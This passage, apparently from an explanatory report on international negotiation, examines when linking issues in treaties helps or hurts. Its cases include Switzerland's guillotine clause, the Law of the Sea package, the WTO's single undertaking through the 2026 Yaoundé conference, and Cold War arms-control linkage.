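The first two conditions require a good result on either issue to outweigh a bad result on the other. The third limits how bad the bad results can be. An earlier draft, Long, Richardson and Stähler's *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements* (2019), has a stricter third condition because one equation omits a factor of *q*. This section uses the version Vaaßen gives.

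If one of the first two conditions fails, pooling spreads failure from one issue to the other. Suppose the first issue is worth 20 if it goes well and −12 if it goes badly, and the second is worth 10 or −3. A country with a bad result on the first issue will leave a pooled treaty even if the second goes well, since −12 + 10 is below zero. With *q* still at 0.6, separate treaties are worth 10.8 and a pooled treaty is worth 8.9.

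Long and colleagues also consider the case where each result is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range. Pooling is then better if the worst possible loss on an issue is less than about 2.07 times the average result. If the average is 10 and the worst loss is 15, the pooled treaty is worth 17.9 and the separate treaties 17.2. If the worst loss is 25, the pooled treaty is worth 18.1 and the separate treaties 18.6. In both cases, choosing the wrong design would reduce the value by less than 5%.

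### Unequal odds and common shocks

Pooling works best when the two issues are about equally likely to succeed. With *G* = 10 and *B* = −3, pooling was better when each issue had a 60% chance of success. If one issue has a 95% chance and the other 25%, separate treaties are worth 9.65 and a pooled treaty 9.46. The second issue will probably go badly, and pooling forces countries to keep it if they want to keep the first.

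The calculations so far assume that one country's luck is unrelated to the other's. But a recession or a worldwide turn against trade can hit both countries at once. In *Take one or more at a time?*, Stähler and Vaaßen (2025) found that such common shocks make separate treaties relatively more attractive.

Vaaßen's formulas show how large the effect can be. If *q* stays at 0.6, *G* stays at 10 and *B* is set to −6, the ranking reverses when common shocks raise the chance of both countries getting a good result on an issue from 36% to 46%, with each country's own chance still at 60%. Separate treaties rise in value from 7.2 to 9.2, while the pooled treaty rises only from 7.66 to 8.44. Both countries now do badly on the same issue more often, and separate treaties let them drop it. One country also less often wants to leave while the other is doing well, which is the problem that pooling was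 meant to solve.

The appeal of pooling also depends on how the issues are correlated. It is greater when a country that does badly on one issue tends to do well on the other, because pooling then acts as insurance, and smaller when both issues tend to go wrong together.

### What the models leave out

In these models, both countries expect to gain from each issue on its own, which is not true of many package deals. In the swap between Northland and Southland, Northland gets nothing from its own tariff cut, so it would immediately leave a separate tariff treaty. Ringfencing is an option only for issues on which each side would have signed a separate treaty, so the case for it does not extend to concessions that governments traded for each other.

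The models also rule out renegotiation. Vaaßen explains that if the countries could reopen the exit rule, a country that did well on one part of the treaty and badly on another would claim to be losing overall so that it could drop the part it disliked. A pooled treaty would then work just like separate ones. Real governments can always reopen a treaty, so pooling deters exit only if members expect the others to refuse to renegotiate.

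A country in the models must also either comply fully with a treaty or leave it. It cannot suspend part of the treaty for a year or two, or accept a modest penalty for breaking one rule. The treaties in the models have only two members, so one country's exit ends the treaty, whereas a treaty with thirty members can survive the loss of one.

### Switzerland's seven treaties

In 1999 Switzerland, which is not an EU member, signed seven treaties with the EU. They cover the free movement of people, air transport, road and rail transport, farm trade, product testing, government procurement and research. Swiss voters approved all seven in a single vote in 2000.

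The seven agreements are separate texts, but the one on free movement, the *Agreement between the European Community and its Member States* and Switzerland, links them. Under Article 25, it could take effect only once both sides had ratified all seven. If either side terminates it, all seven end six months later. The Swiss call this the guillotine clause. It stops Switzerland from keeping its access to European markets while closing its own labour market to Europeans.

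Swiss voters have since decided on several proposals to limit immigration that conflicted with the treaty, including these four.

| Vote | What the proposal required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Immigration quotas, and renegotiation of conflicting treaties within three years | 50.3% in favour |
| November 2014 | Population growth from immigration capped at 0.2% a year, with conflicting treaties amended or else terminated | About 74% against |
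| September 2020 | An end to free movement, by agreement within a year or else by termination | 61.7% against |
| June 2026 | A population below 10 million until 2050, with termination as a last resort | Almost 55% against |

The February 2014 proposal passed, but the EU refused to negotiate quotas. Switzerland then declined to sign a protocol extending free movement to Croatia, which had just joined the EU, and the EU restricted Swiss participation in its research programme. In December 2016 the Swiss parliament passed a law that set no quotas but gave local jobseekers priority for some vacancies. Switzerland also ratified the Croatia protocol, and in 2017 it regained full access to the research programme.

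Fear of losing seven treaties probably explains much of parliament's retreat. But neither side used the guillotine clause, and the penalty Switzerland suffered was the restriction on research, which the EU could impose without ending treaties that its own firms and citizens relied on. The exit models leave out this kind of limited pressure.

Before the 2026 referendum on a population cap, the Swiss Federal Council told voters in its official guide, *Popular initiative*, that Switzerland would have to end free movement if the population stayed above 10 million for two years, and that this would void the other agreements linked to it. Voters rejected the cap, and Reuters' *Swiss reject population cap in referendum avoiding EU clash* (2026) reported that they had put economic stability and ties with the EU ahead of their worries about immigration. The proposal also failed to win a majority of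 cantons, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation.

Of the four proposals, voters narrowly accepted the one that did not mention ending the treaty and rejected the three that did. This fits the idea that the guillotine clause deters exit, but four votes over twelve years are weak evidence, and the proposals differed in other ways. Social Europe's *Switzerland Votes Down a Xenophobic Initiative* attributes one of the rejections to rules that enforce equal pay for equal work in the same place. If those rules persuaded workers that free movement would not undercut their wages, fewer of them would have seen it as a loss, and the clause would explain less of the result.

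The 2026 result also shows how much a pooled treaty can put at risk. About 45% of voters backed a plan that could have ended agreements on aviation and research because of a dispute over immigration.

The 1999 treaty lets a joint committee agree on remedies when a country faces "serious economic or social difficulties". But the committee decides by mutual agreement, so the EU can block any measure that Switzerland wants. Switzerland and the EU have since tried to make the arrangement more workable. An attempt at a broader framework collapsed in 2021, and the two sides finished negotiating a new package in December 2024. According to the *Questions and answers on the broad package of measures*, the package makes the 1999 safeguard more concrete but does not let Switzerland cap free movement.

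Le News' *Switzerland's upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal* (2026) reports that the upper house backed an immigration levy as one possible safeguard measure. The upper house also wants a referendum in which the package would need a majority of cantons as well as of voters. Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026) reports that two committees of the lower house disagree about requiring a majority of cantons. The lower house is due to debate the package in a session that ends on 18 December 2026.

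### Brexit

Long and colleagues use Brexit as their example of a member being unable to leave in part. The United Kingdom arguably wanted to keep free trade in goods with the EU while ending the free movement of workers. The EU would not divide its single market that way, so the United Kingdom left all of it.

Britain got tariff-free trade in goods without free movement, but only through a new treaty in 2020 and with border checks that members do not face. So leaving a pooled treaty need not end all cooperation, although it does in the model. Pooling will do less to deter a government that expects a reasonable replacement. A remaining member that wants to discourage others from leaving has a reason to make the replacement less attractive.

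### Writing the exit clause

A single treaty can tie some parts together and let members leave others separately. The 2020 treaty between Britain and the EU does both. Either side can end the part on police cooperation alone, with nine months' notice. If either ends the part on fishing, however, the parts on trade, aviation and road transport end too. This ties access to British waters, which the EU wanted, to the market access that Britain wanted. Drafters could sensibly start by tying together the concessions that governments exchanged for each other and letting members leave other parts separately.

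A right to suspend one part suits problems that are likely to pass, such as a sudden rise in immigration, but governments can exaggerate their problems. Drafters can require evidence, and the Swiss upper house wants its government to use set thresholds when deciding whether to invoke the new safeguard. Drafters can also require compensation. If suspending an issue requires compensation of 5, a country losing 3 on it will carry on, while one losing 8 will pay and suspend. A country gaining from the issue has no reason to pretend otherwise. Compensation therefore partly replaces inspection, although a rich government may find it easier to pay than a poor one.

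Notice periods vary widely. The seven Swiss treaties end six months after notice, while a protocol in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council decision* (2025) on the new Swiss package can end after three. A member leaving the EU has two years, which the other members can extend by unanimous agreement, as they did three times for Britain. Long notice gives firms time to adjust and governments time to change their minds, but it also forces a country with a serious problem to bear it for longer. Some people need more protection than notice can give. If the 1999 treaty ends, its Article 23 preserves the rights that individuals have already acquired.

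A review date gives members a regular occasion to ask whether each part still works, but much depends on what happens if they do nothing. The free-movement treaty had a first term of seven years and then continued indefinitely unless one side objected. Swiss voters backed its continuation in 2009, with 59.6% in favour. If the treaty had expired by default, its supporters would have had to win approval again on both sides, and a single refusal could have ended all seven agreements. Automatic renewal puts the burden on whoever wants to leave. If the treaty is pooled, drafters can ease that burden by letting members drop or amend one part at a review without reopening the others.

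## All-or-nothing packages among many states: the Law of the Sea and the WTO

Before exit clauses can matter, a conference of 150 states has to stop governments from accepting only the parts of a package they like. In 1958 the first United Nations conference on the law of the sea produced four separate treaties, and governments could join some and not others. The treaty that gave coastal states rights to seabed oil and gas eventually attracted about 20 more parties than the treaty on conserving fish.

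Later negotiators tried to prevent this with the rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Working groups draft chapters on different issues, but every settlement is provisional, so a government can withdraw a concession on fishing if it does not get what it wants on navigation. The conference then combines the chapters into one text. The consensus rule stops a majority from filling that text with its own demands. The text also has to prevent governments from approving the whole package and then ratifying only part of it.

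In an all-or-nothing package, a dispute over one chapter can hold up all the others. The package also puts little pressure on a state that would get most of what it wants without signing.

### What states exchanged at sea

About 160 states took part in the third UN conference on the law of the sea, which met from 1973 to 1982. They agreed not to vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted every effort to reach consensus.

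Coastal states wanted control of the resources off their shores, and they got a territorial sea 12 nautical miles wide and exclusive rights to fish, oil and gas out to 200 miles. The maritime powers, above all the United States and the Soviet Union, worried that wider territorial seas would restrict their navies. Many countries had claimed only 3 miles, and a move to 12 would eliminate the strip of high seas down the middle of more than 100 straits. The maritime powers accepted the wider zones in return for a right of "transit passage" through such straits, which lets submarines stay submerged and military aircraft fly overhead.

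Many developing countries had short coastlines or none, and they wanted a share of the metals on the deep ocean floor. Under the scheme they obtained, a company that applied to mine would have to identify two sites of equal estimated value. A new International Seabed Authority would choose one to reserve for itself or for developing countries, and the company could mine the other. This gave the company no reason to offer a bad site. The Authority's own mining business, the Enterprise, would get start-up money from member states, and private miners would have to sell it their technology.

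Some invented numbers show how such a package holds together.

| | 200-mile zones | Passage through straits | Seabed mining | Whole package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal states | +6 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| Maritime powers | −2 | +5 | −1 | +2 |
| Developing states with little coast | −2 | 0 | +4 | +2 |

Every chapter leaves at least one group worse off, so none would pass by consensus alone, but all three groups gain from the package. (Real states did not fit these groups neatly. The United States was a maritime power and also gained one of the largest 200-mile zones in the world.)

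### Why the United States refused

Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, when the text was nearly finished, and ordered a review. The administration could accept most of the treaty but objected to the mining chapter. It disliked the compulsory sale of technology and the limits on production, which protected countries that mined the same metals on land. The United States also had no guaranteed seat on the Authority's council. After 15 years of commercial mining, three-quarters of the members could amend the mining rules for everyone, which would have bound the United States to terms its Senate had never approved.

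The conference made some changes, but they did not satisfy the United States, which asked for a vote in April 1982. The treaty received 130 votes in favor and 4 against, with 17 abstentions.

In the table, the change of government corresponds to raising the maritime powers' loss on mining from 1 to 4, which leaves them at −1 overall. But a maritime power might have refused to join even with a loss of 1. If it can stay out and still benefit from the chapters on zones and straits, it gets +3 rather than the +2 from joining.

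The United States tried to take the treaty's benefits without joining it. In March 1983 Reagan claimed a 200-mile zone and announced that the country would follow the treaty's rules on traditional uses of the ocean, such as navigation, because they reflected existing custom. Tommy Koh of Singapore, the conference's president, had already objected that states could not claim the treaty's benefits without accepting the whole. He had a point about the bargain, but other governments could do little to enforce it. By then so many countries claimed 200-mile zones that they could hardly deny one to the United States, and no state along a strait was likely to stop American warships while letting Soviet ones through.

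Mining was different, because a bank will not lend a company the money to develop a site until the company has secure title to it. The United States and several allies passed their own mining laws and agreed to respect each other's claims, but most of the world rejected those claims. Staying out of the treaty therefore did not give American companies the secure title they wanted either.

### How the 1994 agreement reopened the package

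The treaty needed 60 ratifications to take effect and reached that number in November 1993. Almost all came from developing countries, which faced paying for the Authority without the richest states. Metal prices had fallen, nobody expected to mine the deep seabed soon, and enthusiasm for state-run enterprises had faded.

In July 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that rewrote the mining chapter. It removed the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, and it released members from any duty to finance the Enterprise's mines, which would start as joint ventures. It also guaranteed the largest economy a council seat and dropped the amendment procedure that the United States had opposed. Any state that later ratified the original treaty automatically accepted the new terms, so the text was still a single package.

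Germany, France and Britain joined over the next three years, and the treaty now has about 170 parties. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the treaty. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in areas beyond any country's jurisdiction.

The all-or-nothing rule therefore held the package together until 1982 but could not protect it afterwards. Developing countries gave up much of what they had won on mining, and the maritime powers gave nothing back on straits. The loss was modest at the time because there was no mining revenue to share. Had mining been profitable in 1994, developing countries would have had more reason to hold out, and industrialized countries more reason to act outside the convention.

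### Accept everything or lose the old agreement

The United States could refuse the Law of the Sea treaty because it kept so much by staying out. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, from 1986 to 1994, the largest economies made sure that other countries would lose a great deal by refusing the package.

The Tokyo Round, which ended in 1979, left its agreements optional, and most developing countries signed few of them. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community wanted worldwide rules on services and on patents, copyrights and trademarks. The patent, copyright and trademark rules became the agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which requires patents to last at least 20 years from the date of application and to cover medicines. India and Brazil had led the opposition to negotiating on services or intellectual property. Developing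 countries most wanted access to rich countries' markets for farm goods and clothing.

The talks stalled repeatedly over agriculture. At a meeting in Montreal in 1988, Latin American farm exporters refused to let the settled chapters go forward without an agreement on agriculture, and two years later a conference in Brussels collapsed over the same issue. The United States and the European Community reached a compromise on farm subsidies in November 1992. A year later all the participants accepted the whole package.

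They did so partly because of how the round ended. The existing trade rules rested on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, and a country that disliked the new package might have expected to keep its rights under the old agreement. The United States and the European Community removed that option by withdrawing from the 1947 agreement and joining the WTO, which had its own, legally separate version of the GATT. A country that stayed out would lose its legal claim to low tariffs in the two largest markets. In a 2002 article on bargaining in the GATT and the WTO, the political scientist Richard Steinberg treated this as an exercise of power through a consensus procedure.

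Suppose a developing country gains 4 from better access for its clothing and crops and loses 6 from the new rules on patents and services. It would reject that package if it could keep the status quo. But if refusing means losing existing market access worth 10, it will sign, because a net loss of 2 is better than a loss of 10. The proposal is a threat because it lowers the country's no-deal outcome. All the participants accepted the Uruguay package, but some of them may have lost from it.

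### Whether developing countries gained

Glenn Harrison, Thomas Rutherford and David Tarr estimated in 1997 that the round would add roughly $90 billion a year to world income in the short run, with most countries gaining and a few losing. Their model covered tariffs, farm trade and clothing quotas but not TRIPS, the main concession developing countries had made. A World Bank report in 2001 estimated that the patent rules, once fully applied, would transfer about $19 billion a year to American patent owners, partly from other rich countries.

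The new rules were also expensive to administer. J. Michael Finger and Philip Schuler calculated that a poor country might spend $150 million, about a year's development budget for many of the poorest countries, to apply the agreements on customs valuation, food safety and intellectual property. The trade economist Sylvia Ostry, who had negotiated for Canada in the round, later called the grand bargain a "bum deal".

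The timing also favoured rich countries. They had ten years to abolish their clothing quotas and could leave products accounting for 49% of the trade until the last day, 1 January 2005. They mostly began with goods that had never faced quotas. China had joined the WTO in the meantime, so when the quotas ended, some of the countries that had bargained for their removal lost sales to Chinese factories.

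The case that the WTO package benefited developing countries depends on what would have happened without the Uruguay Round. In 1988 the United States imposed 100% tariffs on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines. If such pressure had continued, developing countries might have had to accept similar patent rules one at a time and received nothing in return. Under the WTO they obtained a court-like procedure for challenging American tariffs, although its appeals body has not functioned since December 2019.

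*MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu, 2026), a guide to WTO members' reform proposals, finds that developing countries still trace the trading system's unfairness to the Uruguay Round, especially its farm rules. Those rules let rich countries keep large subsidies while restricting the subsidies that poorer countries could introduce.

### The Doha Round and July 2008

WTO members failed to launch a new round of trade talks at Seattle in 1999 but succeeded at Doha in November 2001. According to ERIA, an Asian economic research institute, the idea that new talks would soften the economic downturn took hold in the weeks after the 11 September attacks.

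The Doha talks were again a single undertaking, except for reform of the dispute rules. The mandate allowed members to apply early agreements before the rest were ready, but for ten years they almost never did. Developing countries expected rich ones to cut farm subsidies and tariffs. In return, rich countries wanted the larger developing economies to open their markets to industrial goods and services.

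In July 2008 ministers met in Geneva for nine days. The WTO's director-general, Pascal Lamy, had a list of 20 topics to settle and reported that positions had converged on 18. The talks broke down on the nineteenth, a "special safeguard" that would let developing countries raise tariffs temporarily when farm imports surged. Ministers never reached the twentieth, cotton.

India and the United States disagreed about how much imports had to surge before a country could raise a tariff above the ceiling it had accepted before the round. Lamy's compromise set the trigger at 40% above average imports over the previous three years. India, with support from China and many other developing countries, wanted a trigger closer to 10%. The United States refused to go below 40%.

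If imports grow steadily by 8% a year, each year's total is about 16% above the average of the previous three years. A 10% trigger would therefore let a country raise tariffs every year in response to ordinary growth, and exporters could end up with less access than before the round. To reach a 40% trigger, imports would have to grow by about 19% a year. India answered that by the time imports had risen that far, many small farmers would already have been ruined.

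### Was it the rule or the conflict?

Under the single undertaking, a dispute over one trigger for one type of tariff blocked all 18 settlements. Without that rule, members could have adopted some of the 18 and kept negotiating over the safeguard.

But most of the 18 were not finished agreements, and governments had accepted them only on the assumption that they would get something on the other two. The United States, for example, had offered to lower the limit on its farm subsidies in the hope of gaining new markets. When the talks resumed, the safeguard was no longer the main obstacle. By 2011 Lamy was saying that members could not, at that stage, bridge the gap over industrial tariffs, which was mainly between the United States and the large emerging economies. Even if ministers had compromised on the safeguard in 2008, they would probably have gone on to disagree about another issue.

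What happened after members stopped insisting on the single undertaking is better evidence. At the end of 2011 they agreed to look for results wherever they could find them. Three notable ones followed:

- In 2013 they agreed on trade facilitation, which means simpler and faster customs procedures. Each developing country can set its own timetable and delay some obligations until it has received help in meeting them.
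- In 2015 they agreed to abolish subsidies for farm exports. ECDPM's *WTO in Nairobi* described the wider Doha agenda at that point as having been in stasis for over a decade.
- In 2022 they agreed to limit fisheries subsidies.

So the rule had been holding back some deals. Members reached agreement where their interests clashed least. Customs reform mostly benefits the country that carries it out, and exporting governments had already reduced their export subsidies. Domestic farm subsidies, cotton and the special safeguard remain unsettled, although no rule now ties them to other issues.

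Breaking up the package may have made the remaining issues harder to settle, since a country that already has the customs agreement it wanted has less reason to make concessions on farming. India seems to have anticipated this in 2014, when it held up the trade facilitation agreement for about four months until it received firmer legal protection for its public food stocks.

The Uruguay Round also weakens the case against the rule, since it finished under that rule too. By 2008, however, China, India and Brazil had become too important to leave out, and a country that rejected the Doha package would keep every right it already had under the WTO. No country could make a threat comparable to withdrawing from the old GATT. The conflict of interest was probably the main reason the Doha Round failed, and the rule explains why the easier agreements failed with it.

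The fisheries agreement shows how members can divide a package while keeping its parts partly linked. As IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* explains, it bans support for illegal fishing, for unregulated fishing on the high seas and for fishing depleted stocks without efforts to restore them. It does not ban most of the subsidies that help build oversized fleets. The agreement took effect in September 2025 and will lapse four years later unless members have adopted broader rules or decided to keep it. Countries that wanted only the current bans therefore have some reason to negotiate the broader rules, though it may not be enough. WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026) reports that the chair of the talks hopes to begin negotiating over a text as early as possible in 2027.

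### Yaoundé, March 2026

Trade ministers next met in Yaoundé, Cameroon. No single undertaking bound these talks, but members linked the main decisions anyway.

The most important concerned customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded books and possibly streamed films. Members had renewed a moratorium on these duties since 1998, usually for two years at a time. A second moratorium barred "non-violation" complaints under TRIPS, in which a government challenges a policy that breaks no rule but deprives that government of an expected benefit. The United States wanted the first moratorium to continue and the second to end, while several developing countries wanted the reverse. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* notes that ministers had negotiated the two as a package at earlier conferences.

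That exchange had worked while both sides were content with two years. This time the United States asked for a permanent ban on digital duties, so some developing countries insisted that the two moratoria last equally long. According to Bruegel's *EU policy on the World Trade Organization* (2026), the United States would also agree to a work plan for reforming the WTO only if the digital moratorium was extended for more than two years.

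William Reinsch describes how the conference ended in CSIS's *World Trade Organization Ministerial Post-Mortem*. A five-year extension of the moratorium, with a review after four years, seemed within reach. Then Brazil, joined by Türkiye, refused anything longer than two years. The United States rejected two years as no improvement on the status quo, and the reform plan failed along with the extension.

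*MC14 Reactions* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, listed five parts of an emerging "Yaoundé package". Ministers adopted the part on continuing the fisheries talks. They sent the other four back to Geneva: the reform plan, the two moratoria and a set of measures for the least developed countries. Those countries had no part in the dispute over two years or five, but they did not get extended trade preferences for members that graduate from the category.

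The American ambassador put the final offer on record in *WTO General Council Meeting* (Barloon, 2026). It would have extended the moratoria on digital duties and TRIPS complaints to the end of 2030 and added new language on development. He counted 164 members in favour and two against, and said that the offer would expire with the council's May meeting. Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026) reports that Türkiye dropped its objection at that meeting but Brazil did not. Both moratoria lapsed. A later council meeting also failed to revive the digital moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

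Brazil's motives are disputed. Its stated reason was the lack of progress on agriculture, and Bruegel takes this seriously. Reinsch suspects that Brazil also wanted to retaliate for American tariffs. Either motive would mean that Brazil was linking the moratorium to another issue, whereas a government that wanted to keep the option of taxing downloads would be objecting to the moratorium itself.

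The American link clearly kept members from adopting the reform plan in March. In EEAS's *EU Statement at the General Council meeting, 6-7 May 2026* (2026), the EU said that members had come very close to adopting it. But the plan was only a programme for further discussion. Spisak (2026), in *WTO reform after Yaoundé*, sees the digital dispute as the trigger and argues that members arrived with irreconcilable ideas of the organization's purpose. Later events support this view. Members went ahead with reform talks in June without the plan, and by late October Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) found plenty of ideas but little prospect of agreement. As with Doha, removing the link allowed talks to continue but did not bring positions closer.

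### Agreements among the willing

Members that cannot get consensus can write a plurilateral agreement, which binds only those that join it. A few such agreements sat outside the Uruguay Round's single undertaking, in an annex to the WTO's founding treaty. Members can still add new ones to the annex, but only by consensus, so a country that does not intend to join an agreement can block its addition.

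India has blocked a WTO agreement on investment facilitation. In *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, published by St. Martin News Network, Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal describe the agreement's contents as modest, since it makes investment rules more transparent and simplifies paperwork but does not require any country to open its market. It is backed by 131 members, 94 of them developing countries. India became the only objector after South Africa and Türkiye withdrew their objections.

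Supporters of an agreement on electronic commerce have tried to bypass the opposition blocking it. At Yaoundé, 66 members accounting for about 70% of world trade announced that they would apply it among themselves for the time being. The agreement includes a promise not to charge duties on electronic transmissions. Junio (2026) reports in *MC14 in Yaoundé* that it will take effect once 45 of the 66 have ratified it. The United States has not joined and instead announced a narrower commitment on digital duties with more than a dozen other members.

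By July the e-commerce group had 67 members, and WTO members disagreed over whether it could use the organization's staff and director-general. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan objected not to the agreement's substance but to its use of WTO institutions without WTO members' consent. The United States, which generally favours plurilateral agreements, insisted that this one was not a WTO agreement. Singapore and China defended the arrangement.

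### Flexibility or consensus

Behind these disputes is a disagreement about what a veto is for. Naidu's survey of members' written proposals sets out the main positions.

| Member or group | Position |
|---|---|
| EU | Members should practise "responsible consensus", with abstentions and opt-outs, and blocking should carry a higher political cost |
| United Kingdom | Some members abuse consensus to stop progress; ministers should step in when talks stall |
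| United States | No member should take on obligations without consenting, but willing members must be free to make agreements |
| India | Any departure from a common set of rules needs everyone's consent |
| African Group | Consensus is the only safeguard against fragmentation; mediation could help to break deadlocks |
| China | Groups may move at different speeds, if there are safeguards and others can take part |

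The American argument is hard to answer when an agreement does not affect countries that stay out. A veto protects India from obligations it does not want, but the investment agreement would not impose any on India. The EU adds that treating consensus as unanimity has paralysed the WTO, and it can point to plenty of unfinished business since 2001.

India, the African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) group reply that plurilateral agreements weaken the single undertaking and create several tiers of membership. The linkage argument is that a country can trade its consent on one issue for concessions on another. If 67 members can have digital rules without India, India can no longer ask for concessions on food stocks in return for agreeing to them. Outsiders may also later have to accept rules written by a small group, as many developing countries feel happened with TRIPS.

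This argument is stronger against "closed" plurilateral agreements, whose benefits go only to participants. These can divert trade from countries that had no say in them, whereas a customs or investment reform that helps every foreign firm does those countries little harm. Spisak reports American and European interest in closed agreements. The argument also assumes that withholding consent eventually wins something, but on agriculture it has won little in 25 years. According to the WTO, none of its negotiating areas had returned to substantive negotiations by the end of November 2026, and the agriculture group was still hearing presentations on the history of its talks.

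Developing countries also disagree among themselves. Kanth's *Trade* (2026), an article for the advocacy organization Third World Network, reports that at meetings in the summer of 2026 a large majority of them rejected any change to consensus. Its sources are unnamed envoys. But Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that two-thirds of the ACP group's members have joined the investment agreement, while the group says nothing favorable about plurilaterals.

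In September India circulated principles for safeguards that could make such agreements acceptable. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether India is softening its position or only wants to appear more conciliatory. India submitted the paper as part of the reform talks, and it is unclear whether it would let the safeguards take effect before members had agreed on everything else.

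## Tying and untying issues in arms control

Two rivals negotiating over weapons need only each other's consent, so they can put together a package deal more easily than the WTO's members can. They also have more to lose if one difficult issue delays the rest. American and Soviet leaders repeatedly linked and separated issues during the Cold War.

### Missiles in Cuba and Turkey

On 26 October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, privately offered to remove the nuclear missiles he had sent to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade the island. A day later he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

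President Kennedy could spare the 15 Jupiters, which were obsolete, but a public swap would have made other allies fear that he might bargain away their defences too. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months, as long as Moscow kept quiet about it. Khrushchev announced his withdrawal the next morning. He then sent a letter recording the deal, but Robert Kennedy handed it back. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

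The swap may not have been decisive. Khrushchev also got the promise not to invade Cuba, and he feared an American attack within days. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives, concluded that he had decided to retreat before he heard about the offer on Turkey. If so, the offer only made the retreat easier.

The deal could be kept secret because Kennedy could carry out his part of it without a vote in Congress. Secrecy hurt Khrushchev more, since he had no public concession to show colleagues who thought he had been humiliated.

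### Missile defences and missiles, 1972

Limits on missile defences and limits on missiles depend on each other. If one side builds a defence that can stop 200 missiles, the other can cancel its effect by building 200 more. This is a substantive link in Haas's sense, but the United States and the Soviet Union insisted on it at different times.

In the 1960s the United States wanted to limit missile defences. The Soviet Union was already building one around Moscow, and its leaders held that defence was moral and offence immoral, according to an account from the PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute. The two sides compromised by agreeing to negotiate on both. By 1970 their positions had switched. The Soviet Union would have signed a treaty on defences alone, while President Nixon insisted on including offensive missiles, which the Soviets were building quickly and the United States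 was not. In each period, the side less eager to limit defences demanded that the two issues be negotiated together.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each side two small defensive sites. The other agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

The two sides might have limited defences even without the linkage. The technology was expensive and easy to overwhelm, and the American programme had survived a Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. The freeze on launchers also required little change from the United States, which had no plans to build more. Neither agreement limited the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides later added more.

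Linking offensive and defensive weapons helped to produce two signed agreements. The United States warned that it might leave one of them, the ABM Treaty, if a fuller agreement on offensive weapons did not follow within five years. None did, but the United States did not act on its warning and stayed in the treaty until 2002.

### Kissinger's wider linkage

Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, also tried to tie arms talks to Soviet conduct around the world. In February 1969 Nixon told senior officials that cooperation in one place could not last long alongside confrontation in another. He and Kissinger hoped Moscow would press North Vietnam to settle the war, and put off the arms talks until that November.

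The Soviet Union gave Nixon little help with North Vietnam. Soviet leaders may not have been able to deliver what he wanted, since North Vietnam could turn to China if they pushed too hard. The threat to withhold arms control was also weak, because Congress, American allies and much of Nixon's administration wanted the talks for their own sake.

The best evidence for Nixon's linkage policy comes from May 1972, when he mined North Vietnam's harbours two weeks before he was due in Moscow. Soviet leaders went ahead with the summit, and Kissinger thought they had too much at stake to cancel. That is plausible, but they had other reasons to want the meeting, including Nixon's visit to China three months earlier. Their tolerance of an American attack on an ally also does not show that linkage could get them to make that ally end the war.

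By January 1976 the Soviet Union was arming one side in Angola's civil war and supporting the Cuban troops fighting there. Kissinger still went to Moscow for arms talks. He argued that limiting missiles was not a favour to the Soviet Union that Washington could grant or withdraw. This is also a good argument against his original policy of tying arms control to Soviet conduct elsewhere.

President Carter carried out such a threat in January 1980, when he asked the Senate to delay SALT II, a new arms treaty, because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. Soviet troops stayed for nine years. The treaty was already in trouble in the Senate, so shelving it was a smaller penalty than it seemed.

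### Okinawa but not Taiwan

Nixon had more leverage over Japan, which wanted Okinawa back, and he linked the island's return to limits on Japanese textile exports. Musgrave traces this link through White House tapes and telephone transcripts. Kissinger and a Japanese envoy, using the code names "Dr. Jones" and "Mr. Yoshida", planned the leaders' November 1969 summit almost line by line. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato promised to restrain textile exports but insisted that the promise stay secret.

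Sato then failed for nearly two years to keep his side of the bargain. Textile exporters were an important part of his coalition, and because the deal was secret he could not openly argue that the return of Okinawa depended on their cooperation. Kennedy's secret promise on Turkey had not required such cooperation. In September 1971 Nixon gave Japan until 15 October to settle. Japan signed on the day of the deadline, and the Senate approved the return of Okinawa on 10 November.

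Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong were also selling more textiles to the United States. In April 1971 Treasury Secretary John Connally suggested threatening to withdraw American troops from countries that refused to limit exports. Another adviser suggested giving Taiwan two or three submarines as an inducement. Nixon rejected both ideas. He was secretly arranging his opening to China, and any bargaining over Taiwan's defence could have upset what he called a "much bigger game".

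Yet these exporters also accepted textile limits in October 1971. They faced trade pressure, as Japan did, but the textile issue wasn't linked to their security. Perhaps trade pressure would have been enough for Japan too. The comparison is imperfect, because the smaller exporters' talks were on hold pending Japan's, and these exporters had less reason to hold out once Japan, their biggest competitor, had agreed.

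### A link imposed by Congress

In October 1972 the United States agreed to tax Soviet goods at the same rates as goods from most other countries, and the Soviet Union agreed to settle its wartime debts. Congress had to approve the tariff cut. Moscow had recently imposed a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, many of them Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying normal tariff rates and government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration. The president could waive the rule for a country that gave assurances about emigration.

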